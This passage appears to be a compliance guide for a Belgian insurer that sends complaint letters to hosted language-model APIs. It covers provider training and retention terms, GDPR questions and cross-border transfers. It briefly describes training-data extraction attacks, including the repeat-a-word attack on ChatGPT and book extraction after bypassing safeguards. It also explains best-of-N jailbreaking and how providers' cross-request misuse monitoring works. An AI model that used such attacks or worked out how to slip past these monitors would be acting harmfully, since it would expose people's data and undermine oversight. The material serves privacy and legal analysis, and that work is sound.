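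The table shows whether each provider trains on customers' text. The entries for Google, Microsoft and the Chinese provider DeepSeek reflect their terms in 2025, so a customer should check the current terms before relying on these entries.

| Provider | Consumer accounts | Business subscriptions | Free API use | Paid API | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | No by default | Yes, if the customer shares its traffic in return for free tokens | No, unless the customer opts in | Late 2026 |
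| Anthropic | Yes, if the user agrees | No by default | Same as paid API | No by default | Late 2026 |
| Google | Yes, unless the user changes the activity setting | No, without permission | Yes, except for customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | No | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Yes in many countries, with an opt-out | No | No separate free tier for Azure OpenAI | No, without permission | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Yes, unless the user opts out | No comparable product | No separate free tier | Get a written commitment first | 2025 |

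Google's exception for European customers would protect the Belgian insurer even on the free tier. It might not protect letters that the insurer gives to a software contractor in India if the contractor uses them for testing on its own free account.

### Exceptions that are easy to miss

Feedback buttons are the easiest exception to trigger. If an employee on a Team or Enterprise plan clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic first unlinks the conversation from the user's and customer's IDs, but this does not remove a policyholder's name from a letter in the chat. The plan's owner can disable the buttons with the "Rate chats" setting.

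OpenAI has a similar button in the Playground, a web page where programmers try out prompts. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the button is off by default. Once an organisation's owner enables it, a programmer can use it to send OpenAI the conversation so far, including uploaded files. The insurer's summariser has no such button, but the insurer's programmers may well test new instructions on real complaints in the Playground. On consumer accounts, giving feedback lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* did not mention this.

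Organisations can also volunteer sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for training, as described in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. A session might include complaints if a programmer used real ones to track down a bug. Anthropic's explanation of its role as a processor lists this programme as the only exception to its promise not to train. A customer has to read Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* to find both the programme and the feedback exception in one place.

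Discounts are more tempting. OpenAI gives some API customers free tokens if they let it use their prompts and answers to evaluate and train models. For its smaller models, the allowance is 2.5 million or 10 million tokens a day, depending on the customer's usage tier. At 1,000 tokens each, including the instruction and the summary, the insurer's 1,333 daily complaints would use 1.33 million tokens, so it could process them all for free if eligible. An engineer asked to cut costs might see this as an easy saving, although only an organisation owner can turn sharing on. OpenAI also offers up to seven free evaluation runs a week to customers who share their evaluations, and lower prices for using models produced by reinforcement fine-tuning to customers who share that training data.

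Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. If the insurer fine-tuned a model on old complaints to improve its urgency ratings, the training would serve the insurer's purpose, and the provider could remain a processor. By default, OpenAI does not train its own models on fine-tuning data, and it promises not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with anyone else. But the fine-tuned model might memorise details from the complaints, and deleting the uploaded file wouldn't remove them.

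Text that a provider's safety systems flag can also become training data. On consumer plans, Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, regardless of the user's choice about training, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Anthropic promises never to train on retained API data without the customer's express permission. That promise should also cover the prompts it keeps for 30 days under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

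OpenAI's position on flagged API data is less clear. In its June 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content to "develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement, but reserves the right to use it to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Training a classifier to recognise threats of arson could fit either description. The insurer should ask OpenAI in writing whether it ever trains classifiers on flagged letters.

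### Checking a setting

At OpenAI, an organisation owner should check the data controls for the whole organisation and for each project, because sharing can be on for only some projects. The owner can also group usage by service tier in the usage dashboard. If any tokens are labelled "data sharing incentive", the company has been sharing traffic. A missing label does not rule out sharing, because a customer can share data without qualifying for free tokens. Accounts with zero data retention cannot opt in, so they cannot start sharing by accident.

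The owner of an Anthropic account should check the "Rate chats" setting and find out whether anyone has enrolled the company in the Development Partner Program. The insurer should save dated screenshots of the settings and copies of the terms, because providers sometimes revise their pages without making the changes obvious. It can't check the settings on employees' personal accounts, which is another reason to forbid employees from using those accounts for complaints.

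None of this proves that the provider keeps its promise. The customer can see the setting, but not the files that go into the next training run. OpenAI's SOC 2 audit, an independent check of its controls, covers security and confidentiality, but the auditors may not have traced API data to check that none reached a training set. The insurer could ask whether they did.

A suspicious customer could send an invented complaint containing a random six-digit claim number as a marker, then test which number later models rank as most likely. If a model ranked the right number first out of a million possibilities, coincidence would be an implausible explanation. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) recommends random markers of this kind because most other tests have no reliable false-positive rate. But failing to find the number would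 not prove that the provider hadn't trained on the complaint, since models don't retain most of what appears only once in their training data. Many hosted models also don't provide the probabilities needed for the ranking.

The insurer therefore has to rely mainly on the contract. If the provider breaks a written promise not to train on the data, the insurer at least has a claim against it.

### What the insurer needs if it allows training

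Because a provider that trains for its own benefit is a controller, an insurer that turned on data sharing would need a legal ground for disclosing its policyholders' letters. It would first have to satisfy the principle of purpose limitation. Unless people have consented or a law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the insurer to assess whether that use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The assessment covers the link between the purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. The policyholder wrote to get her physiotherapy paid for. Improving an American company's general-purpose model has almost no connection with that purpose, and she would not expect her letter to be used for it.

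The insurer could claim a legitimate interest, either its own in a discount or the provider's in a better model. It would then have to show why training requires identifiable complaints instead of invented ones. This argument is weak even for letters about late payments. For letters that mention illness, the only realistic exception under Article 9 is explicit consent, which few policyholders would have a reason to give.

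OpenAI relies on the customer to check what it shares for training. An organisation that shares data confirms that it has the appropriate permissions, and OpenAI asks it not to include sensitive or confidential information. Complaint letters often contain such information. An insurer that shared them could turn sharing off the next day, but this would not remove the letters from a model that had already been trained on them.

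### How models memorise text

During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make the next token in each training text more probable. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, for example that "refused to" often precedes "pay" in complaints. If a passage is distinctive or appears many times, its exact wording can become so probable that the model reproduces it, an effect researchers call memorisation.

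Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extracted memorised training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then attacked ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200 in queries.

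Providers have since added defences, but models still memorise training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70.3% from Grok 3, without having to bypass any safeguards. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. GPT-4.1 yielded only 4%.

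A famous novel is an extreme case because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. A complaint letter might occur only once in the training data, and a model has limited room for such details. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are mostly weights). If that holds for larger models, one with 70 billion parameters could store about 31 gigabytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of training text take up about 60,000 gigabytes, roughly 1,900 times as much. Text can be compressed, but not enough for the model to keep most of the wording.

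A general model is unlikely to memorise any particular complaint, but a policyholder whose letter is memorised could still be harmed. Repetition makes memorisation more likely. People who get no answer write again and paste in their earlier letters, so the angriest correspondence may appear five or six times in the data.

The risk is probably higher for a model that the insurer fine-tunes itself. A month's complaints contain perhaps 24 million tokens, far less than a general model's training data, and fine-tuning often goes through the same examples several times. An employee who asks such a model to summarise one letter could see details from another.

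### Does a model contain personal data?

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that language models store no personal data, even if they can reproduce it, so storing a model is not processing under the GDPR. On this view, people cannot request access to the model itself or its correction, but they keep these rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs.

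The authority's argument starts with how a model splits text into tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's weights record that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is information about the German language, not about Mia Müller. The authority contrasts these fragments with the identifiers in judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which serve to point to a particular person or object.

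The authority also doubts that successful extraction attacks change the legal position. Data count as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. In its view, the $200 attack took much more effort than its price suggests, because the researchers also needed expertise, time and nine terabytes of data to check the results against. It adds that some attacks might be illegal under German law.

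The argument about tokens would also imply that a letter saved in Word contains no personal data, because its characters reveal nothing individually, yet nobody doubts that it does. The argument about effort is better, but it confuses extracting data with proving where they came from. Researchers needed the nine terabytes to show that the passages were memorised, whereas a stranger who gets someone's phone number from a chatbot can call it without that proof. Whole books have also been extracted without bypassing any safeguards, which weakens the claim that extraction takes a sophisticated attack, at least for text that appears often.

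Other German institutions disagree with Hamburg. The federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a copyright claim by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, and held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies. Copyright law has a different test from data protection law, but the court rejected an argument similar to Hamburg's, that a model contains only statistical patterns.

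The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information can relate to a person even when it is encoded as mathematical relationships. A model counts as anonymous only if, for everyone in its training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. The test covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

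Authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They can look at how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy (adding random noise so that no single record has much influence), and how well the model resisted known attacks. Passing a test is evidence only about the attacks in that test. A model that anyone can query may need more rigorous testing than one only a company's employees can use.

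The EDPB's approach is more convincing because it depends on what people can get out of a model. It is also safer for a Belgian insurer to follow. Hamburg reasonably worries that if every model contained personal data about millions of strangers, a company that downloaded one would have duties to people it could not identify. But a customer that only calls an API does not hold the weights, and both authorities agree that the GDPR covers its prompts and the answers it receives.

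### If the developer trained the model unlawfully

The disagreement affects whether the insurer must worry about how the provider built the model. Hamburg considers only the developer responsible for unlawful training and sees no effect on customers. The EDPB distinguishes three situations.

In the first scenario, one company trains a model unlawfully and then uses it, with personal data still in the weights. This could happen if the insurer fine-tuned a model on health complaints without a valid exception. An authority would have to judge whether the infringement makes the later use unlawful too. If the insurer relied on legitimate interests for that use, the infringement would count against it in the balancing test. An order to delete the data would prevent the insurer from using them later.

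In the second scenario, a different company uses a model that still contains unlawfully processed data. That company is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing, and the EDPB expects it to have appropriately assessed how the developer trained the model. It can't ignore an infringement that an authority or court has already established.

In the third scenario, the developer trained the model unlawfully but made it truly anonymous before anyone used it. The GDPR then does not apply to operating the model itself, and the earlier infringement does not affect the customer's use. Here the EDPB reaches the same result as Hamburg, but only if there is evidence of anonymity beyond the provider's assurance. The GDPR still applies to the complaints the insurer sends to the model.

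The insurer's position is closest to the second situation, because few providers have shown that their models are anonymous. The fit isn't perfect, since the EDPB describes a company that has acquired a model, while the insurer only sends requests to one. A short assessment is still sensible. The insurer should record:

- what the provider discloses about the sources of its training data, and whether any came from a personal data breach;
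- whether an authority or court has found that training this model broke the law, starting for OpenAI with the Italian decision on ChatGPT and the litigation that followed;
- which filters stop the model from revealing training data, and whether users can get around them.

The level of detail needed in the assessment depends partly on the risk to the people in the training data. A summariser that works from a letter in its prompt is unlikely to produce facts about strangers, so a page or two should be enough. A chatbot that answers questions about named people would need much closer examination. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that includes a statement of compliance with data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive.

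If a developer infringes data protection law, the EDPB's opinion allows for an order to erase part or all of the training dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself. The insurer could lose the model that sorts its complaints even if it complied with every rule itself, so it should have another one tested and ready.

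## Establishing what the provider keeps and for how long

A provider that never trains on a complaint may still store it for a month, or sometimes for two years. Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR (storage limitation) ties the storage period to the purpose of the processing but sets no fixed limit, so the controller has to choose one and be able to explain it. The article allows longer storage for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, but not for detecting misuse.

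The principle applies to each copy separately. The insurer may need the policyholder's letter for years in case she sues over her physiotherapy. The provider needs its copy only until it returns the summary, a few seconds after the insurer sends the prompt. If the provider keeps the copy any longer, it must have another purpose, usually to make a feature work or to detect misuse.

### What stays behind by default

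How long the provider keeps data depends on which parts of the API the insurer's programmers use. The table lists the periods that OpenAI and Anthropic give.

| Data | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days for most features |
| OpenAI: saved responses | At least 30 days, unless the request turns storage off |
| OpenAI: conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
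| OpenAI: uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| OpenAI: vector stores (document collections that a model can search) | Until the customer deletes them, then 30 more days |
| Anthropic: ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: batches | 29 days |
| Anthropic: uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Anthropic: flagged prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |
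| Anthropic: safety scores for flagged material | Up to 7 years |

OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Its overview of saved responses is also easy to misread. The entry for the Responses endpoint is "None", but the exceptions listed further down include the default setting, under which responses are saved.

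"Until deleted" is the riskiest entry in the table because the customer is responsible for all deletion. Suppose a programmer writes code that opens a new OpenAI conversation for every complaint, so that staff can ask follow-up questions, but nobody writes code to delete the conversations. After a year OpenAI would hold 480,000 of them, and the insurer would struggle to name a purpose for keeping most of them.

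Anthropic gives two different answers about how long it keeps ordinary prompts. Its developer documentation says that it does not retain prompts and answers by default, except for Covered Models. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Anthropic deletes them within 30 days. Both statements can be true, since a prompt deleted at once is also deleted within 30 days, but other evidence favours the longer period. Anthropic's settings call 30-day retention "standard". When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for Covered Models, it also told customers without zero data retention that nothing would change for them, which makes sense only if it could already keep their prompts for 30 days. The insurer should assume 30 days for every Claude model unless it has zero data retention, and ask Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

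With a 30-day log, the provider holds about 40,000 of the insurer's complaints at any time. Suppose Anthropic's classifiers flag 0.1% of them, or 40 a month, and Anthropic keeps each flagged complaint for two years. The number of flagged complaints it holds would level off at 960, about 920 of them older than anything in the ordinary log. If it keeps the safety scores for seven years, they would eventually number 3,360, mostly for complaints it has already deleted. A score may still be personal data if someone can connect it to a policyholder, for instance through a request identifier in the insurer's records.

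### Who can get zero data retention

Customers of both companies have to ask for zero data retention. OpenAI must approve the customer, which must also accept additional requirements. Once approved, the customer can apply the setting to its whole organisation or to single projects. Anthropic's customers request it from the sales team. Anthropic applies it to one organisation at a time, so if the insurer opens a second Anthropic organisation for its life insurance business, the new organisation starts without zero data retention.

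OpenAI also offers a weaker arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. It keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, but still allows OpenAI to store application state. A customer who wants conversations saved but not logged for abuse monitoring might prefer it. For a summariser that saves nothing, the two arrangements have nearly the same effect.

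Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic can still keep flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. Its arrangement excludes the Claude Console, the website where programmers manage their account and try out prompts, so it doesn't cover a real complaint that a programmer pastes there to test an instruction. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check them.

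OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It calls this Safety Retention. It may then keep requests that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. An insurer that has promised policyholders zero retention should make sure the notice reaches someone who will recognise that the promise may no longer hold.

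### How one feature can undo the arrangement

Suppose the insurer has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, and an engineer moves the complaints to overnight batches. The batches run without errors, but Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. After a month, Anthropic holds about 38,700 letters, although the insurer's records show it holding none.

Anthropic does not consider this a breach of the arrangement. According to its documentation, customers who use an ineligible feature choose to give up zero data retention for that data. The same applies to uploaded files and to code that the model runs on Anthropic's machines. Customers who use its separate arrangement for American health data get an error message when they request most ineligible features. Anthropic could presumably do the same for everyone with zero data retention, and it should, because an engineer who sees no error has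 no reason to suspect a problem.

Under zero data retention, OpenAI treats every request as if the programmer had turned off response storage, even if the request asks for the response to be stored. OpenAI can still retain data from batches, files, conversations and vector stores.

The insurer can protect itself by sending all requests through a single internal program that allows only approved features. A written policy would take less work, but an engineer who switches to batch requests probably won't have read it.

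### The 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's logs

A court can override a provider's retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and the newspaper and other publishers later argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that might be evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

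The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team subscription and ordinary API traffic. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API traffic under zero data retention. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, and in October the court approved an agreement between the parties that confirmed this. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

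If the insurer had been using the ordinary API at the time, the answers to about 181,000 complaints would have accumulated over those 136 days, in addition to those already in the log. The insurer might have told policyholders in good faith that the provider deleted everything after 30 days, and that statement would have been false for months.

The insurer's privacy notice should therefore describe 30 days as the normal retention period and mention that legal duties can extend it. The order is also a good reason to choose zero data retention, because a provider can't preserve logs it never made. A court could in theory order a provider to start making them, but this court did not.

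### Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and designated both as Covered Models. It required 30-day retention for all traffic to the two models on every platform that offered them. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models but had to accept 30-day retention to use the new ones.

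Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that checks each prompt separately may miss an attack that can be detected when the prompts are analysed together. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic later added in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

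By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it only through a controlled procedure, for example after a classifier flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

Customers with their own confidentiality duties objected at once. Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge, that Microsoft, concerned about customer data and confidential information, was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the new requirement. Microsoft's cloud is also one of the services that sell the model to other companies.

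On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to both models because of a US export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and the retention rule applied again.

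The rule still applies by default to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic designated as a Covered Model on 9 November. A customer with zero data retention can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep zero retention in the others. The insurer's programmers could use Fable 5.2 in one workspace while the complaints go to an older model in another.

### Whether Bedrock data left Amazon

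The loudest complaints came from Amazon Bedrock customers, many of whom had chosen the service because the makers of the models never saw their data. In its launch post of 9 June, AWS told them to select a mode called "provider_data_share" before using Fable 5, and said that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS documentation from that month described the mode as an instruction to retain data and share it with the model's maker.

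However, AWS (2026) wrote in a second launch notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure", and Anthropic wrote on its support page that retained data from Bedrock stayed with Amazon.

Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that both accounts could be true if the text stayed on Amazon's machines while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. This is plausible, but it would not have helped customers much. As Securosis pointed out, Anthropic would have become a sub-processor with access to prompts and answers wherever they were stored. Customers would have had to update their contracts, records and lists of sub-processors. A German user quoted by InfoQ called the change a "deal breaker".

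Securosis also criticised how AWS introduced the mode. A single API request could change the setting for a whole account, and security teams had no warning that it existed. AWS did provide a way for companies to block every mode except zero retention, but Securosis says it was not available at launch.

By 1 September AWS had replaced sharing with its own review. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* shows a developer switching an account to the new mode, "aws_review", under which the text stays with Amazon. The account had been set to share data with model providers since 9 June, which illustrates how long a setting can outlive the afternoon on which somebody tried a new model. AWS now describes its modes as follows:

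| Mode | What Amazon may keep | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing; requests to models that require retention fail | Nobody |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy provides for | Amazon's systems, for safety and abuse prevention |
| aws_review | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, if the model requires it | Amazon's staff, if the model requires it |
| provider_data_share (old) | The same as aws_review | The same as aws_review |

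With a fifth value, "inherit", a project uses the account's setting, and an account uses the model's default. New accounts start with "inherit", so a customer that has never changed the setting may not have zero retention for every model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, for instance, if a classifier flags a request, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically.

The mode is only a permission, so selecting aws_review doesn't make Amazon keep requests to a model such as Claude Opus 4.8. Still, "none" is the safer setting for the complaints, because it stops an engineer from moving them to Fable 5.2 by accident.

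AWS says on its retention page that its staff may review any request to Fable 5, but on its abuse detection page it limits human review to flagged requests. The insurer should ask AWS which is right before telling policyholders who may read their data.

It is also unclear whether any Bedrock customer's text reached Anthropic in June. AWS says it does not share content with model providers "today", but that statement does not cover the earlier period. A company that sent personal data to Fable 5 on Bedrock that summer should ask AWS in writing whether Anthropic received it, in case someone makes an access request.

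### Monitoring data that the customer holds

OpenAI moved first to offer an alternative. On 19 August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts that serious misuse may be visible only across several requests. It proposes to look for such patterns without letting its employees see the text:

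1. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related requests together.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The customer can look up the text in its own storage and choose whether to share it, for example in an appeal.

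If the insurer's system flagged a policyholder's letter threatening to burn down a branch, OpenAI might learn that the account had produced a severe alert about violence. OpenAI wouldn't learn who wrote the letter or what it said unless the insurer disclosed that.

OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its current documentation describes a similar option, Private Retention, for customers whose zero data retention OpenAI has withdrawn for a model. OpenAI keeps their text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews it "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI could comply with a legal demand to review the text only if someone other than the customer can decrypt it. The insurer should ask who holds the keys before treating the two options as equivalent.

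Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, when it released Fable 5.1. The company says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. It has three parts, and a customer can use any of them:

- The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account.
- The customer encrypts the data with its own keys.
- Automated systems review the traffic, and no Anthropic employee has to read any of it.

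The systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the use of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

The two systems differ in what the provider learns. Anthropic stresses that alerts go to the customer, which works well if a thief is using the insurer's key but badly if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic's immediate classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, but OpenAI's category and severity signal gives it a more direct way to act on patterns that only appear over time.

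Retention for 30 days is still the default for Covered Models, and only eligible customers can avoid it. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore goes too far in presenting the change as a reversal. Some eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them. A complaint summariser that only the insurer's staff use should count as internal. On Bedrock this temporary arrangement runs until 31 December 2026, and Amazon's documentation provides for 30-day retention to resume on 1 January. An insurer that relies on the arrangement needs to know what will happen to its letters from that date.

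Both companies compare their systems to zero data retention, which is accurate only for the provider. The insurer must now store the text instead, so that the software can analyse it. This gives the insurer a new archive of perhaps 40,000 letters, which could be broken into and needs a deletion date. Policyholders are better off because fewer organisations hold their letters and no stranger reads them, but the insurer should not tell them that nobody keeps a copy.

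A customer also can't easily check how a provider's software behaves while it reads the stored text. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical guarantees are stronger than policy alone. Remote attestation, for example, lets a customer verify what software is running on someone else's machine. Tetali also lists difficulties with these systems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a difficulty because a customer that has verified one version of the software knows little about the next.

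### Whether 30 days are necessary

The GDPR permits a 30-day log only if there is a reason for keeping it that holds for the data in question. Willing went too far in writing that regulated companies had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

These logs serve a purpose that the insurer partly shares, since it wants to find out if someone steals its API key. The number of requests might expose a thief who sends 50,000 in one night, but not one who sends twenty a day asking for help with extortion. Catching the second thief requires comparing the text of requests over time. How long that takes is less clear. Anthropic explains why it needs to store more than one request at a time, but not why it chose 30 days over ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all use 30 days, which looks more like an industry habit than a calculation.

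Necessity also depends on the alternatives. Amazon keeps only flagged requests for most OpenAI models on Bedrock. This affects far fewer people, but it would miss the attacks that Anthropic describes, in which no single request stands out. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing are a stronger argument against provider-held logs, because they are meant to detect the same patterns while the customer keeps the text. If they work as well as the companies expect, a provider will find it difficult to explain why it must hold readable copies itself. Both systems are new, so an authority would probably accept provider-held logs for a while, at least from customers who can't yet get either system.

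A simpler alternative for the insurer is to use an older Claude model with zero data retention, if that model rates urgency about as well. Anthropic requires 30-day retention because its strongest models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. That reason doesn't apply to the older model, and summarising a letter about physiotherapy requires neither ability. The insurer can compare the two models on the same old complaints that it uses to estimate the error rate. If Fable 5.2 finds 790 of the month's 800 urgent letters and the older model finds 785, finding five more is a weak justification for storing 40,000 letters. If the older model finds only 600, the justification is much stronger, because the worse ratings would harm policyholders.

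Proportionality then requires the insurer to weigh the intrusion on people's privacy. Keeping a complaint about a late payment for a month in an encrypted log that staff rarely open is a modest intrusion. Keeping a letter about depression in the same log is a larger one, which the insurer can avoid by not sending such letters to any model that requires retention.

The two-year period for flagged material is much harder to defend than the 30 days. It may be justified for a confirmed attack, since the evidence could help Anthropic recognise the attacker later. But classifiers make mistakes, and may flag a letter because a despairing policyholder mentions suicide. Once a reviewer has established that such a letter is not an attack, Anthropic has no apparent reason to keep it for the remaining 23 months. The insurer should ask Anthropic to delete flagged letters as soon as a reviewer clears them.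 If Anthropic refuses, the insurer should record that Anthropic may keep up to 960 letters for two years, and consider this when deciding which complaints to send.

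## Sending personal data out of the European Union

Chapter V of the GDPR (Articles 44 to 50) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Union, so that companies can't escape European rules by moving data abroad. The restrictions apply even if nobody abroad keeps a copy, for example if a provider with zero data retention sends a customer's letter to the United States and deletes it within seconds.

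### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data but does not define "transfer". Under guidelines the EDPB finalised in 2023, a transfer occurs when a controller or processor that is subject to the GDPR for the processing sends personal data, or makes them available, to another controller or processor outside the European Economic Area (EEA).

Giving someone outside the European Union remote access to personal data counts as a transfer. If a support contractor in Manila opens a letter stored on a server in Dublin, the provider has transferred it to the Philippines, even though the file stays in Dublin. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data were well enough protected there. TikTok appealed.

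If an employee of the insurer reads complaints on her laptop during a trip to Boston, that is not a transfer, because she is part of the insurer. The insurer still has to consider whether taking the laptop there is secure.

### Which legal tool to use

A company should first check whether an adequacy decision under Article 45 of the GDPR covers the recipient. If one does, the company can send the data as freely as it could to another EU country. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

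Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, one of the safeguards in Article 46. The European Commission adopted the current set in 2021, with separate modules for different combinations of controllers and processors. Companies may add to the clauses but not weaken them.

Contractual clauses bind the companies that sign them but not foreign governments. The exporter therefore has to do a transfer assessment to check whether law and practice in the destination country would stop the recipient from complying with the clauses. The assessment should record what data go there, which authorities could demand them, how often they do, and what extra protection is possible.

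Encryption is often the best extra protection, but it does little for data sent to a hosted model, because the model computes on readable text. In its 2021 recommendations on transfers, the EDPB could not think of a technical measure that would protect data from authorities with excessive powers when a cloud service needs to read that data. The insurer's assessment therefore depends mainly on whether American law is acceptable.

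Article 49 contains exceptions for particular situations, such as when a person explicitly consents after being warned of the risks, or when the transfer is needed for a legal claim. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly. An insurer could use the one for legal claims to send a single file to its lawyer in New York, but not to send 40,000 complaints a month to a model.

### Following a complaint from Belgium to California

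The insurer's contract is with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, so the transfer happens when that company passes a letter on, not when the insurer gives it the letter. OpenAI's data processing agreement allows the Irish company to do this on the basis of standard contractual clauses or an adequacy decision. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) states that the group's own companies use the clauses among themselves. The exporter is therefore OpenAI Ireland, and the importer is its American affiliate, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

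Module Three, which covers transfers from one processor to another, should apply because OpenAI Ireland is the insurer's processor and the American company is a sub-processor. The agreement doesn't state this. Its schedule names an exporter and modules only for data under British law, where the customer is the exporter and Module Two applies if the customer is a controller. A Belgian lawyer who went straight to the schedule could easily fill in the wrong names.

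If the insurer's software calls OpenAI's ordinary API address, the letter may travel from Brussels straight to an American server without passing through an Irish one, which makes it less clear who the exporter is. OpenAI Ireland still looks like the exporter, because the customer instructs it to process European data and it engages the American company. But an authority might give more weight to the route and treat the insurer as the exporter. The insurer would then need its own clauses with the American company. It should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing who the exporter is for direct API calls.

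Even if OpenAI Ireland is the exporter, the insurer has work to do. Under the EDPB's Opinion 22/2024, a controller remains responsible for transfers further down the chain. It can rely on documents that its processor prepared, but it must assess them and be able to show them to an authority. The insurer should request:

- a list of the companies outside the EEA that could receive or open its letters, with the country and the legal tool for each;
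- a copy of the clauses between OpenAI Ireland and the American company, including the module;
- the transfer assessment and its date, because one written before June 2026 will not cover recent changes in American law.

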